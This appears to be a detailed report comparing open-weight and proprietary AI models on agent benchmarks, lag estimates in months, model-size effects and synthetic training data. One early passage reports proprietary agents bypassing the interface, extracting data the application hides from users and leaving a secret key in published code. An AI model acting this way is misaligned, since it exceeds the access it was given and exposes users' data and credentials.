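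Most of this analysis concerns proprietary models, so it explains why long tasks are hard better than it explains why open-weight models trail. The main evidence on why they trail comes from MiniMax M3, which scored zero on 45% of tasks, compared with 31% for Opus 4.7 and 19% for GPT-5.5. It also had the highest share of what the researchers call churn among the four models compared, at 24% of its activity, and often switched back and forth between writing code and using the visible programs. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote code, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort evenly between the two. The researchers suggest that failing to settle on an approach is a cause of failure. With one run per model, it could just as well be a result of failure, since a stuck model has good reason to try something else.

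Kimi K3 may share the tendency to guess. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), warns that the model may make unexpected decisions for the user when the user's intent is unclear. That would hurt its score on a task like the travel claim, where the agent is supposed to stop and ask. But only six of the 108 tasks test this directly, so it can't account for much of the difference in overall scores.

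An agent can score highly while working in ways its user would not accept. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their attempts, and in about 14% they extracted data that the application hides from users. In one case, an agent successfully published a project's code but left a secret access key in it. The researchers report such side effects separately from the main scores. They audited only the two proprietary models for these shortcuts, so it is unknown whether open-weight models take them more or less often.

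## Months behind: public benchmarks, private benchmarks and combined indices

The gap can also be measured in time, as the number of months since a proprietary model first reached the level of today's best open-weight model. A lag in months can be compared across tests, whereas a five-point gap may be large on one test and trivial on another. Most estimates from 2026 fall between two and ten months, and much of that spread comes from how researchers calculate the lag.

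### Clocks that start and stop

One way to measure the lag is to set threshold scores on each benchmark, usually 5% apart, and count the time between the first proprietary model passing a threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. In 2026, researchers collected about 110 of these lags from 17 benchmarks. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds when it came out on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, passed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The researchers count a pair of models only once per benchmark, even if it accounts for several thresholds.

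The method assumes that each benchmark has results for every important model, which is rarely true. The researchers left out a threshold when a missing model would probably have changed the lag a great deal. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgments, and the researchers overruled some of them, always to include a data point. The first model to pass a threshold has also often scored a little above its usual level, and most benchmarks test more proprietary models than open-weight ones, so proprietary models have more chances to cross early by luck.

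The 4.3 months can be read as how long o1-preview's lead would last, counting forward from September 2024, or as how old that lead was when R1 closed it in January 2025. People often want the forward-looking figure for today, meaning the time until open-weight models match the current frontier, but nobody can know it until that happens. The researchers therefore use the backward-looking figure and assign each lag to the open-weight model's release date. If the gap is widening, today's proprietary models will keep their lead for longer than this figure suggests.

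A backward-looking lag can also be much longer than the distance between a new open-weight model and the frontier. Suppose proprietary models first pass 30% in January, 40% in April and 50% in July, and no open-weight model passes any of these levels until one scores 52% in September. The lags at the three levels are then eight, five and two months. The average lag is five months, although the new model is only two months behind the proprietary model that first passed 50%.

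### Public and private tests

Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. In both groups the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

Open-weight models may lag further on private benchmarks than on public ones because their developers train towards the public tests. Developers may fail to remove published questions from their training data, or they may keep adjusting a model until its public scores rise. The other possible explanation is hosting. People who run private tests don't want their questions to reach the developer, so they often rent the open-weight model from an outside company that promises not to keep the data. A fault in that company's set-up can make the model perform slightly worse without anyone noticing, and the private tests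 would then overstate how far the weights themselves lag.

Hosting faults probably can't explain the whole difference. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI equates a lag of about four months with 8 points, roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A fault would therefore have to lower an open-weight model's score by about 8 points to add four months to its lag, and testers would probably notice a drop that large. A smaller fault could still add a month or so. Testers could check by running a public benchmark through the same outside companies to see whether the lag on that benchmark grows.

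The subject of a benchmark may also matter. The lag was longest on reasoning benchmarks, but all three of those are private, so this could be due to their subject, their privacy or both.

The scores vary in quality. Only six of the 17 benchmarks have scores from a single independent evaluator that ran every model under comparable conditions. Developers reported about 70% of the scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and most of those on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This mainly affects the lags for 2023 and 2024. The private tests may also have been exposed, since OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath and the ARC-AGI puzzles have passed through the interfaces of the companies being tested. Either could have raised proprietary models' scores and made the lag on private benchmarks look too long.

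The researchers suspect that the gap is wider still on real work, where proprietary developers have more customers and more varied data to learn from. They call this speculation, but the results of a small trial at Epoch AI are consistent with it. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks from the organisation's own work. The proprietary models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

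### Why three, four and seven months can all be right

Estimates of the lag differ partly because researchers disagree about what counts as catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on its index and found the last date on which the best proprietary model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. To test significance, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores and counted an open-weight model as level with the proprietary one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

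The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must score higher outright. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which is five months older, scored 153.5. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so Kimi K2.6 probably counts as matching Gemini 3 Pro under the lenient rule, but not under the strict one.

The measured lag also depends on the end date. On another combined index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the lag at 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot AI released the weights, and at 93 days on 3 December, although the model had not changed. The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model replaces the leader, so a daily average like Epoch AI's tends to be longer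 than a lag measured on release day. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that the model was already available through Moonshot AI's own interface on 23 October. Counting to that date gives a lag of 52 days.

How far a model trails the frontier can also vary widely between tests. In Raschka's comparison, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning problems, the model matched GPT-4, which was by then more than a year old.

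In cybersecurity, estimates of the lag for 2026 range from four to seven months. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, the best open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its score of 160 fell between those of GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), which puts the lag at six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

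The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, which came out in June. GLM-5.2 matched a proprietary model from February on narrow tasks, a lag of about four months, but on longer exercises it matched only one from the previous November, a lag of about seven months. This is consistent with the difference between OSWorld-Verified and OSWorld 2.0.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also found that GLM-5.2 matched a February model in cybersecurity, but that its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Open-weight models are therefore not necessarily further behind in cybersecurity than in other areas.

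The estimates also disagree on whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's average was three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and rose to four months in early 2026. Raschka's release-day figures fell from 130 days for DeepSeek R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI's analysis ended before either Kimi model came out, so the lag may have grown and then shrunk. But Raschka's figures cover selected releases, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out in December.

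### The lag on OSWorld-Verified

All these measures use mostly text. The 17 benchmarks are largely science and mathematics questions, coding tests and puzzles, and none involves operating a desktop or a robot. Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test uses 60 photographs from three builds, but it measures reasoning about pictures rather than action. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about seven months behind on this test.

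The threshold method also works on OSWorld-Verified, the test of short desktop tasks. The next table covers general-purpose models run without an added agent framework. The scores come from Yutori's copy of the benchmark team's results, except for Kimi K3's, which Moonshot AI reported. The dates are Epoch AI's release dates, except in the last row, where Raschka's figures imply the date for Claude Fable 5 and Tunguz (2026) gives Kimi K3's.

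| Threshold | First proprietary model | Released | First open-weight model | Released | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (62.9%) | 29 Sep 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (63.3%) | 27 Jan 2026 | 120 days (3.9 months) |
| 70% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (72.1%) | 17 Feb 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (73.1%) | 20 Apr 2026 | 62 days (2.0 months) |
| 80% | Claude Fable 5 (86.0%) | 9 Jun 2026 | Kimi K3 (84.8%) | 16 Jul 2026 | 37 days (1.2 months) |

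The lag fell by more than two-thirds in under a year. These lags are short even for a public benchmark, possibly because developers could already train for the original OSWorld, released in 2024. Moonshot AI made all three open-weight models, so the trend mostly reflects one company's progress.

Missing results make the lower two rows uncertain. The benchmark team's results don't include Claude Opus 4.6, which came out 12 days before Sonnet 4.6 and scores higher on Epoch AI's index. If Opus 4.6 would have passed 70%, the lag at that threshold was 74 days. At 80%, another proprietary model missing from the results may have passed before Fable 5, so the 37-day lag is best read as a minimum. That lag would also be longer if Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights some days after launching the model, as it did with K3.1 Pro.

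The choice of dates matters as much here as for the combined indices. The benchmark team did not list Fable 5 until 1 August, after Kimi K3 had come out. By listing date, the first proprietary model past 80% was Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, on 9 July, only a week before Kimi K3.

The short lag at 80% also depends on the choice of threshold. Fable 5 also passed 85%, but Kimi K3 just missed it. The largest open-weight NorthCUA model had passed 85% by November, so the lag at that level was around five months, or less if another open-weight model passed it sooner.

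Counting specialised models could reverse the result at 80%. Holo3-35B-A3B, which H Company trained for computer use, averaged 80.4% over two runs and entered the benchmark team's results on 20 April 2026, seven weeks before Fable 5 came out. The results don't show which models have public weights, but if Holo3 counts as open-weight, an open model reached 80% first. Its average was only just above 80%, however, and its two runs differed by several points.

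Agent frameworks, by contrast, lengthen the estimated lag, because developers used them to get proprietary models past each threshold sooner. The table compares the dates of these framework-assisted results with those of the same three Kimi models.

| Threshold | First framework using proprietary models | Listed | Lag to the Kimi model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | CoACT-1, with 150 steps | 4 Aug 2025 | 176 days (5.8 months) |
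| 70% | Agent S3, choosing from ten attempts | 11 Dec 2025 | 130 days (4.3 months) |
| 80% | Pointer, with Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 May 2026 | 56 days (1.8 months) |

This comparison puts the Kimi models at a disadvantage because they had no such help, but the lag shrinks here too. This may be partly because the top scores on OSWorld-Verified have little room left to rise.

OSWorld 2.0 still has room for higher scores. Fable 5 has passed a partial score of 60 on it, so the open-weight lag at that threshold began on 9 June at the latest, and Kimi K3 did not reach the threshold. A backward-looking measure of lag leaves out that threshold until an open-weight model passes it.

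## Model size: what more parameters buy within one family

Larger models usually score higher. Comparing models that one team trained in similar ways at several sizes shows the effect of size better than comparing models from different developers. In the OpenCUA project, the success rate on the short desktop tasks of OSWorld-Verified rose from 26.6% at 7 billion parameters to 45.0% at 72 billion, although the largest model also had more training data. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, moving to a newer generation often raised scores more than a large increase in size did.

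### From a screen recording to a training example

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) trained open-weight models on AgentNet, a collection of recordings of people using their own computers. The public part has 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps, from more than 140 applications and 190 websites. Collecting the data and generating the accompanying reasoning cost about $32,000.

Suppose a person records the task of inserting a table with five rows and two columns into a slide. A program in the background captures the screen as video, along with every mouse movement and key press. The recording then goes through four steps:

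1. Software compresses the raw signals, which can number in the thousands, into a short list of actions. A run of key presses becomes one "write" action, for example.
2. It pairs each action with a picture of the screen from just before. For a click, the picture has to come from before the mouse started moving, because a pointer already resting on the "Insert" menu would give away the answer.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares the screen before and after each action and judges whether the step was correct and necessary. If the person opened the wrong menu, Claude explains the mistake, and training skips that step.
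4. Claude writes the reasoning that leads to each correct action. It already knows what the person did, and a red marker shows it where they clicked. It also sees its own comments on earlier steps, so the reasoning after a mistake can describe how to recover.

In each training example, the model receives the goal, the earlier actions and up to three screenshots, and learns to produce the reasoning and the next action. The reasoning is synthetic, but people performed the actions.

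The reasoning seems to matter a great deal. Fine-tuning on 27,000 recordings without it gave a success rate of 4.4%. The full recipe, which also included other changes such as general text and image data, reached 18.5% with the same number of recordings. In a narrower test, replacing an older, shorter style of reasoning with this error-checking style raised the score from 11.5% to 15.3%.

### Scores at three sizes

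The table gives results on OSWorld-Verified with a limit of 100 steps. The fourth column counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Size | Before training | After training | Any of three attempts | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Not reported | 26.6% | 36.5% | 200 billion |
| 32B | 3.9% | 34.8% | 45.1% | About 95 billion |
| 72B | 5.0% | 45.0% | 53.0% | About 266 billion |

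Size made little difference before training. The untuned 72-billion-parameter model completed 5.0% of tasks, while the much smaller Kimi-VL-A3B completed 10.3%. After training, the differences between sizes were far larger than the variation between runs, which was about two points at most.

The step from 7 to 32 billion parameters is the cleaner comparison. Both models trained on about 38,000 recordings, and the larger one saw fewer training tokens in total, so extra data doesn't explain its 8-point lead. However, the smaller model learned everything together, while the larger one first learned to read and locate things on the screen and then to carry out tasks. Training the larger model also took about twice as much computation, assuming computation is proportional to parameters times tokens.

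Wang and colleagues also trained the 72-billion-parameter model on more human recordings and on 8,000 trajectories that OpenAI's o3 had produced on an Ubuntu desktop, with help from a model that locates things on the screen. By the same estimate, its training used about six times as much computation as the 32-billion-parameter model's. The gain per doubling of parameters was about four points between the two smaller models and about nine between the two larger ones, which suggests that the extra data and computation contributed to the largest model's improvement. All three models used only supervised fine-tuning at this stage, so reinforcement learning on desktop tasks can't explain the differences.

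Training closed 54% of the gap with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 61.4%, at 32 billion parameters and 71% at 72 billion. For the older Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 41.5%, the shares are 82% and 110%, meaning the larger model outscored it. Synthetic data doesn't account for all of the improvement, because people supplied most of the actions in the training data. Those human actions may also explain how the largest model overtook Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the reasoning it was trained on and which XLANG Lab lists at 35.9%.

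Size matters less when a model only has to choose the next action in a recorded task. On a test of this kind, the untuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.0% and the untuned 32-billion-parameter model 64.8%. Training raised the scores to 75.2% and 79.1%, which cut the difference from 17 points to four. In PCA-Bench, too, fine-tuning the smaller LLaVA helped more than switching to the larger one. But the trained models that were four points apart on single actions were eight points apart on whole tasks.

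### More data or more attempts at the same size

Wang and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL on different amounts of data. It scored 9.8% after training on 7,000 recordings from Ubuntu, the operating system that OSWorld uses, and 18.5% after training on 27,000 recordings, most of them from Windows and macOS.

Training on almost four times as much data added 8.7 points, about the same as the 8.2 points gained from 4.6 times as many parameters. The comparison is rough because the two results came from different starting models and probably different step limits. A developer pays for extra data once, but extra parameters make every later use of the model more expensive.

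More attempts can also make up for a smaller size. With three attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model solved slightly more tasks than the 32-billion-parameter model with one, and the 32-billion-parameter model with three attempts matched the 72-billion-parameter model with one. An older 7-billion-parameter version's success rate rose from 18.4% with one attempt to 39.2% with 16. A small model can therefore do many tasks that it doesn't do reliably, and larger models do better partly because they are more reliable.

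These figures assume that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Using a smaller model several times also doesn't always save computation. If all attempts are equally long, three by the smallest model take less computation than one by the middle model, but three by the middle model take more than one by the largest.

### Total and active parameters

Many recent models have two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number active for each token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so the two are equal. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router picks a few of many alternative blocks, called experts, for each token. The total count determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count largely determines how much computation each token takes. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, for example, has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion of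 them, about 4%, for each token.

The next table lists scores for two generations of Qwen models. The Qwen3-VL scores come from the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) and are for the versions that reason at length before acting. The Qwen3.5 scores for the two smallest models come from Qwen's description of them, those for the middle three from a copy of Qwen's description in Unsloth's *Qwen3.5-27B*, and those for the largest from Alibaba Cloud's launch post. In the AndroidWorld test, models carry out tasks on a live phone system.

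| Model | Total | Active | OSWorld-Verified | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2B | 2B | 19.0% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4B | 4B | 31.4% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8B | 8B | 33.9% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 30B | 3B | 30.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 32B | 32B | 41.0% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 235B | 22B | 38.1% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 4B | 35.6% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 9B | 41.8% | 57.8% |
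| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 27B | 56.2% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35B | 3B | 54.5% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122B | 10B | 58.0% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B | 17B | 62.2% | 66.8% |

In the older generation, the number of parameters active per token predicts desktop scores better than the total number. The dense 32-billion-parameter model beat the 235-billion-parameter model, which uses fewer than 32 billion per token, and the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model scored slightly below the dense 4-billion-parameter model. Similarly, OpenCUA's mixture-of-experts version, with 16 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, scored below a dense 7-billion-parameter version trained on the same recordings, though the mixture-of-experts version also had less training.

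The pattern does not hold in Qwen3.5. The 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model uses only 3 billion parameters per token, yet it beat the dense 9-billion-parameter model by 13 points and came close to the dense 27-billion-parameter model. Qwen released the two smallest models about a week after the middle three and may have trained them differently, which would make them a poor guide to the effect of size.

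Even within a generation, these models differ in more than size. Alibaba's team used stronger models as teachers for its lightweight Qwen3-VL models, so a small model's score partly reflects what a larger one learned. This probably makes size look less important than it would if each model were trained without a teacher.

Among the larger Qwen3-VL models, reasoning at length affected desktop scores more than size did. It raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 32.6% to 41.0% and the 235-billion-parameter model's from 31.6% to 38.1%. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 33.9% with or without it.

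### A newer small model beats an older large one

Qwen3.5 came out in February and March 2026, a few months after the Qwen3-VL report. On OSWorld-Verified, Qwen3.5-9B scored 41.8% and Qwen3.5-27B scored 56.2%, compared with 38.1% for Qwen3-VL-235B.

The 27-billion-parameter model uses more parameters per token than the older model, which makes its result less surprising. The 9-billion-parameter model has fewer parameters than the older model, both in total and per token, but its lead is under four points. The strongest evidence comes from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which scored 16 points higher than the older model with about a seventh of the parameters, both in total and per token.

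Desktop scores rose more between Qwen generations than with model size within Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 24 points higher than Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model of similar size, while going from 35 billion to 397 billion parameters within Qwen3.5 added eight points. By September 2026, Qwen3.8-27B had reached 84.3%, 28 points above Qwen3.5-27B.

The hosting company Doubleword retired Qwen3.5-397B on 30 October 2026 and recommended Qwen3.8-27B as its replacement, according to its product page *Qwen3.5 397B A17B*. The newer Qwen3.6-27B also scored slightly higher than Qwen3.5-397B on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test without images. *Qwen3.6 27B UD MLX 3bit*, a copy of another Qwen model description, reports scores of 77.2% and 76.2%, respectively.

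The cause of the gains is less clear. Qwen credits several changes, including a new architecture, training on text and images together from an early stage, and reinforcement learning across very many agent environments. The Qwen3-VL report describes reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding, visual puzzles and similar tasks, but learning from trajectories for operating computers. Practice in live environments is therefore a plausible cause of the desktop gains, but Qwen has not published a comparison that changes only this factor.

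Better screen reading is a less likely cause, at least for the small models. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports overall scores of 0.446 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.415 for Qwen3.5-9B, and the two generations' 4-billion-parameter models score almost the same. Within each generation, however, larger models read substantially better.

The larger models gained more from the new generation. On desktop tasks, scores rose by four points at 4 billion parameters, eight at 8 to 9 billion, 15 for the dense models of about 30 billion, and 24 for both the smaller and the larger mixture-of-experts models. In WildAWM, a later study of reinforcement learning in synthetic computers, the larger model also gained more. A bigger model may therefore learn more from the same training, in which case it makes little sense to divide a score into parts due to size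 and to training.

Phone scores track model size less closely. The dense models of about 30 billion parameters gained 15 points on desktops but almost nothing on AndroidWorld, and the best phone score in the table belongs to a model with only 3 billion active parameters. Some of the desktop gain may come from training that was especially similar to OSWorld.

The developer also reported all these scores itself. In a discussion on Qwen's page for the 9-billion-parameter model, users reported a much lower OSWorld-Verified result and asked for the original settings. They had allowed only 15 steps and adapted the harness for Qwen3-VL, so their result doesn't show that the published score is wrong.

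### Proprietary models of unknown size

These results don't show how much of a proprietary model's lead comes from size. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the largest OpenCUA model by 16 points, but Anthropic has not published how many parameters Claude has. A bigger open-weight model trained with the same recipe might catch up if Claude has 700 billion active parameters, but if it has 70 billion, the lead must come from something else, such as better data or more reinforcement learning.

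Price doesn't establish a proprietary model's size, since it also depends on hardware, demand and profit margins. Even a published parameter count would be of limited use unless it gave both total and active parameters. A small proprietary model may also have been trained on the outputs of a much larger one that its owner never released.

### Size and the gap on short and long tasks

On short desktop tasks, larger open-weight models once came clearly closer to proprietary ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released a day after the first Qwen3.5 model, scored 72.1%. It led the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 by 30 points, the 27-billion-parameter one by 16 and the largest by 10. By September, Qwen3.8-27B was within two points of Claude Fable 5, so an open-weight model no longer needed hundreds of billions of parameters to come close on this test.

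The OpenCUA results suggest that model size matters more on long tasks, but this evidence is indirect because OSWorld 2.0 appeared after OpenCUA and Qwen3.5. The 72-billion-parameter model solved an average of 20.7 tasks involving several applications, 2.2 times as many as the 7-billion-parameter model's 9.3. On all other tasks it solved 1.6 times as many. Its successful attempts were also longer, averaging 17 steps compared with 10, although this could be because it takes more steps to do the same task.

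The simple calculation used earlier for OSWorld 2.0 also suggests that, for models at this level, more parameters alone would have done almost nothing to close the gap on long tasks. Qwen3.5-397B leads Qwen3.5-27B by six points on 30-step tasks. That lead would make it three times as likely to finish a 318-step task, but with predicted success rates of only 0.7% and 0.2%.

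## Generated images and demonstrations: CoSyn, MMAT-1M and small web agents

Better training examples can also improve a small model, and stronger models can now generate those examples in bulk. In 2025 and 2026, researchers fine-tuned open-weight models, mostly of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on generated pictures of text, tool-use records and web sessions. One 7-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-4V at reading charts and documents. On live websites, small models beat some older proprietary agents but performed worse than the models that generated their training data.

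### Pictures drawn from code

Charts, receipts and web pages usually start out as code. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Text-Rich Image Understanding via Code-Guided Synthetic Multimodal Data Generation*, used this fact to build CoSyn, a system that generates pictures of text along with questions about them. For a nutrition label, it would work like this:

1. The system chooses a topic, using a one-sentence description of an invented person to add variety.
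2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet makes up the contents, such as the serving size and the grams of sugar.
3. Claude writes code that lays out the label, and an ordinary program runs the code to produce the picture.
4. GPT-4o mini reads the code, without the picture, and writes questions, answers and explanations.

In symbols, for a request *q*, code *C*, image *I* and text *T*:

P(I, T | q) = P(C | q) · P(I | C) · P(T | C)

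The image and the text both depend only on the code. No model has to read the image, so a misread number can't make an answer wrong. GPT-4o mini could still make arithmetic mistakes, but the numbers it starts from are exact.

CoSyn produced 400,000 images, including charts, tables, circuit diagrams and sheet music, with 2.7 million rows of questions and answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained partly on this data averaged 80.9% on seven tests of text-rich images. GPT-4V, by then more than a year old, averaged 72.8%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 76.2%.

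The synthetic data accounts for only part of the model's score. The model also trained on about a million images from other academic collections and 138,000 from the tests' own training sets. Adding the synthetic data to the tests' training images raised the average score by 3.6 points. A version trained without the tests' images scored 74.7%, just above GPT-4V. Without the synthetic data, that version scored 14.1 points below GPT-4V, so by this measure CoSyn closed the whole gap.

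ScreenQA, which asks about screenshots, has a large effect on these comparisons. GPT-4V scored 41.6% on it and the best CoSyn model scored 80.1%. Without ScreenQA, the best model's lead falls from eight points to three, and the version trained without the tests' own images is four points behind GPT-4V. All three proprietary models scored about 40% on ScreenQA, so strict marking may partly explain their low scores. On another test, Yang and colleagues found that the marking program rejected "Tuesday to Thursday" because the official answer was "T-Th".

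A test of 100 questions about photographed nutrition labels avoids the problem of models having already trained on a benchmark's training set. The model trained on all 400,000 synthetic images matched GPT-4V on this test. Training on only 7,000 generated labels was enough to beat most of the open models, some of which were trained on millions of images.

These tests measure perception rather than decisions, and a model that reads every price on a page can still buy the wrong item. Yang and colleagues came closer to action by generating training data for pointing. They had a language model edit an image's code to mark the answer with a coloured dot, and a program then read off the dot's exact coordinates. ScreenSpot tests whether a model can find where to click to follow an instruction. Training on 65,000 synthetic images gave a score of 68.0%, compared with 68.5% for 155,000 images labelled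 by people. Training on both sets gave 74.9%, while GPT-4o scored 18.3%.

Even there, the instruction usually specifies what to click, and the model only has to find it. VisualAgentBench numbered the elements on the screen so its models didn't have to locate them, but they still failed most tasks.

### A million examples of tool use

In *MMAT-1M*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Baidu generated examples in which a model must also decide which tool to call. They started with about 1.09 million questions and answers from five public collections. GPT-4o then wrote out the reasoning that leads to each answer. As it did so, it could search the web or call programs that describe a picture, read its text, or find objects and faces.

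Because GPT-4o already had the answer, it sometimes skipped steps in a calculation or wrote reasoning that led to a different answer, then gave the correct one anyway. In a second pass, GPT-4o checked for both faults and added "reflections", passages in the reasoning that identify and correct them. The data contains about 58,000 reflections. Gao and colleagues rated just over 89% of the examples as high quality, so up to about 120,000 were not.

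The table shows the effect on InternVL2.5-8B, an open-weight model. OCRBench, which has a maximum of 1,000 points, appears here as a percentage.

| Test | Before | After | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench (visual illusions) | 49.8 | 55.8 | 56.2 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 69.4 | 74.4 | 76.5 |
| MMMU (academic subjects) | 53.1 | 57.3 | 70.7 |
| MMStar (general reasoning) | 62.4 | 65.3 | 65.1 |
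| OCRBench (reading text) | 81.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 |
| MathVision (mathematics) | 20.1 | 21.7 | 30.4 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 64.5 | 64.8 | 60.0 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 84.1 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| Average | 60.7 | 63.4 | 65.6 |

The average rose by 2.7 points, which closed 55% of a fairly small gap. On three of the eight tests, the untuned model already beat its teacher, GPT-4o, or came within a point of it, so it had little to learn from GPT-4o there. The questions also came from public collections that the model may have seen before, in which case only the reasoning was new.

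Without training, adding the tools lowered the model's average over these eight tests and a ninth from 57.9 to 55.0. With training, the average rose to 61.3, or to 60.2 if the training data left out the reflections. Part of what the model learned was therefore how to use tools without being misled by them, though it learned this imperfectly. Gao and colleagues' step-by-step method did worse on OCRBench than a version that gives the model all the tool results at the start, which they blame on misread text.

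The ninth test, Dyn-VQA, requires web searches. When the model received a well-chosen query for the last search, training raised its score by 8.8 points, from 35.2 to 44.0. With the ordinary query, the score rose from 27.0 to 36.8, closing 39% of the gap to GPT-4o, which scored 52.0. The gain depended on the search results, since a trained model with every tool except web search scored 35.4, almost the same as before training. Searching helps less on the other eight tests because most of their questions concern what is in the picture.

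### How Fara-7B and MolmoWeb got their demonstrations

Using a website takes a sequence of choices, so a generated example has to record a whole session. Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025), in *Fara-7B*, describe how Microsoft produced 145,603 such sessions for about $1 each. Suppose the system starts from a web page about a film:

1. A language model works out what visitors to the page might want and writes a task, such as booking two tickets at a particular cinema. For most of the data, an agent instead explored a random site and revised its task as it went.
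2. Two agents attempt the task. One plans and watches for loops, while the other clicks and types. Both run on OpenAI models, such as o3 and GPT-5.
3. Three verifiers, also language models, check the attempt. They ask whether the actions fit the request, whether the attempt earns at least 80% on a list of criteria, and whether the screenshots support the final answer.
4. Software converts the teacher's choices of numbered page elements into screen coordinates, because the student will see only screenshots.

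The agents stop before any step that commits the user, such as paying for tickets. Microsoft then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the successful sessions and on other data about locating and describing parts of a screen.

In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used Gemini 3 Flash as a teacher. It worked without screenshots, using only the accessibility tree, a text outline of a page's links, buttons and fields. Software saved a screenshot at every step so that the student model could learn to make the same choices from images. After a language-model judge removed the failed sessions, 70,000 trajectories remained. A system of three cooperating agents added 35,000 more.

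Another 16,000 came from a program that followed links through a map of each website. A language model then wrote a task to match where the program had ended up. MolmoWeb's training data also includes 36,000 human demonstrations, and Ai2 said it would release all the training data.

### Scores against teachers and proprietary agents

All three tests in the next table use live websites, and DeepShop covers shopping. Every agent had up to 100 steps. Agents marked "with numbered marks" also received page data that the two small models did not get.

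| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 73.5% | 34.1% | 26.2% |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 78.2% | 35.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MolmoWeb's main teacher | 85.6% | 44.8% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5 with numbered marks | 90.6% | 57.7% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o with numbered marks | 65.1% | 34.6% | 16.0% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 70.9% | 42.9% | 24.7% |

Fara-7B beat GPT-4o on two of the three tests and matched it on the third. It trailed GPT-5, one of its teacher models, by 17 to 24 points. *Fara-1.5* reports that Microsoft's full two-agent system later scored 67% on Online-Mind2Web, about twice Fara-7B's score.

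MolmoWeb-8B trailed Gemini, its teacher model, by seven points on WebVoyager, nine or ten on Online-Mind2Web, 13 on DeepShop and 14 on WebTailBench, Microsoft's set of less common tasks. Ai2 generated some of the training tasks by imitating those in the first two tests, but not the last two. The gaps were smallest on the tests that had shaped the training data, which suggests the wider gaps are more typical.

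GPT-5 was also no longer the strongest competing model when MolmoWeb's paper appeared in April 2026. *Fara1.5*, by Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, reports that GPT-5.4, released that March, scored 83.4% on Online-Mind2Web, about 48 points above MolmoWeb-8B. The Decoder similarly criticized Ai2's tests of locating screen elements for using older proprietary models.

These scores are rough. OpenAI's agent scored 42.9% on Online-Mind2Web in Microsoft's runs but 58.3% on the test's public leaderboard. The scores also depend on language models' judgments of whether each attempt succeeded. Human annotators who checked Fara-7B's attempts at the WebVoyager tasks put its success rate at 62%, compared with 73.5% from the language-model judges, and they were stricter with the other models too.

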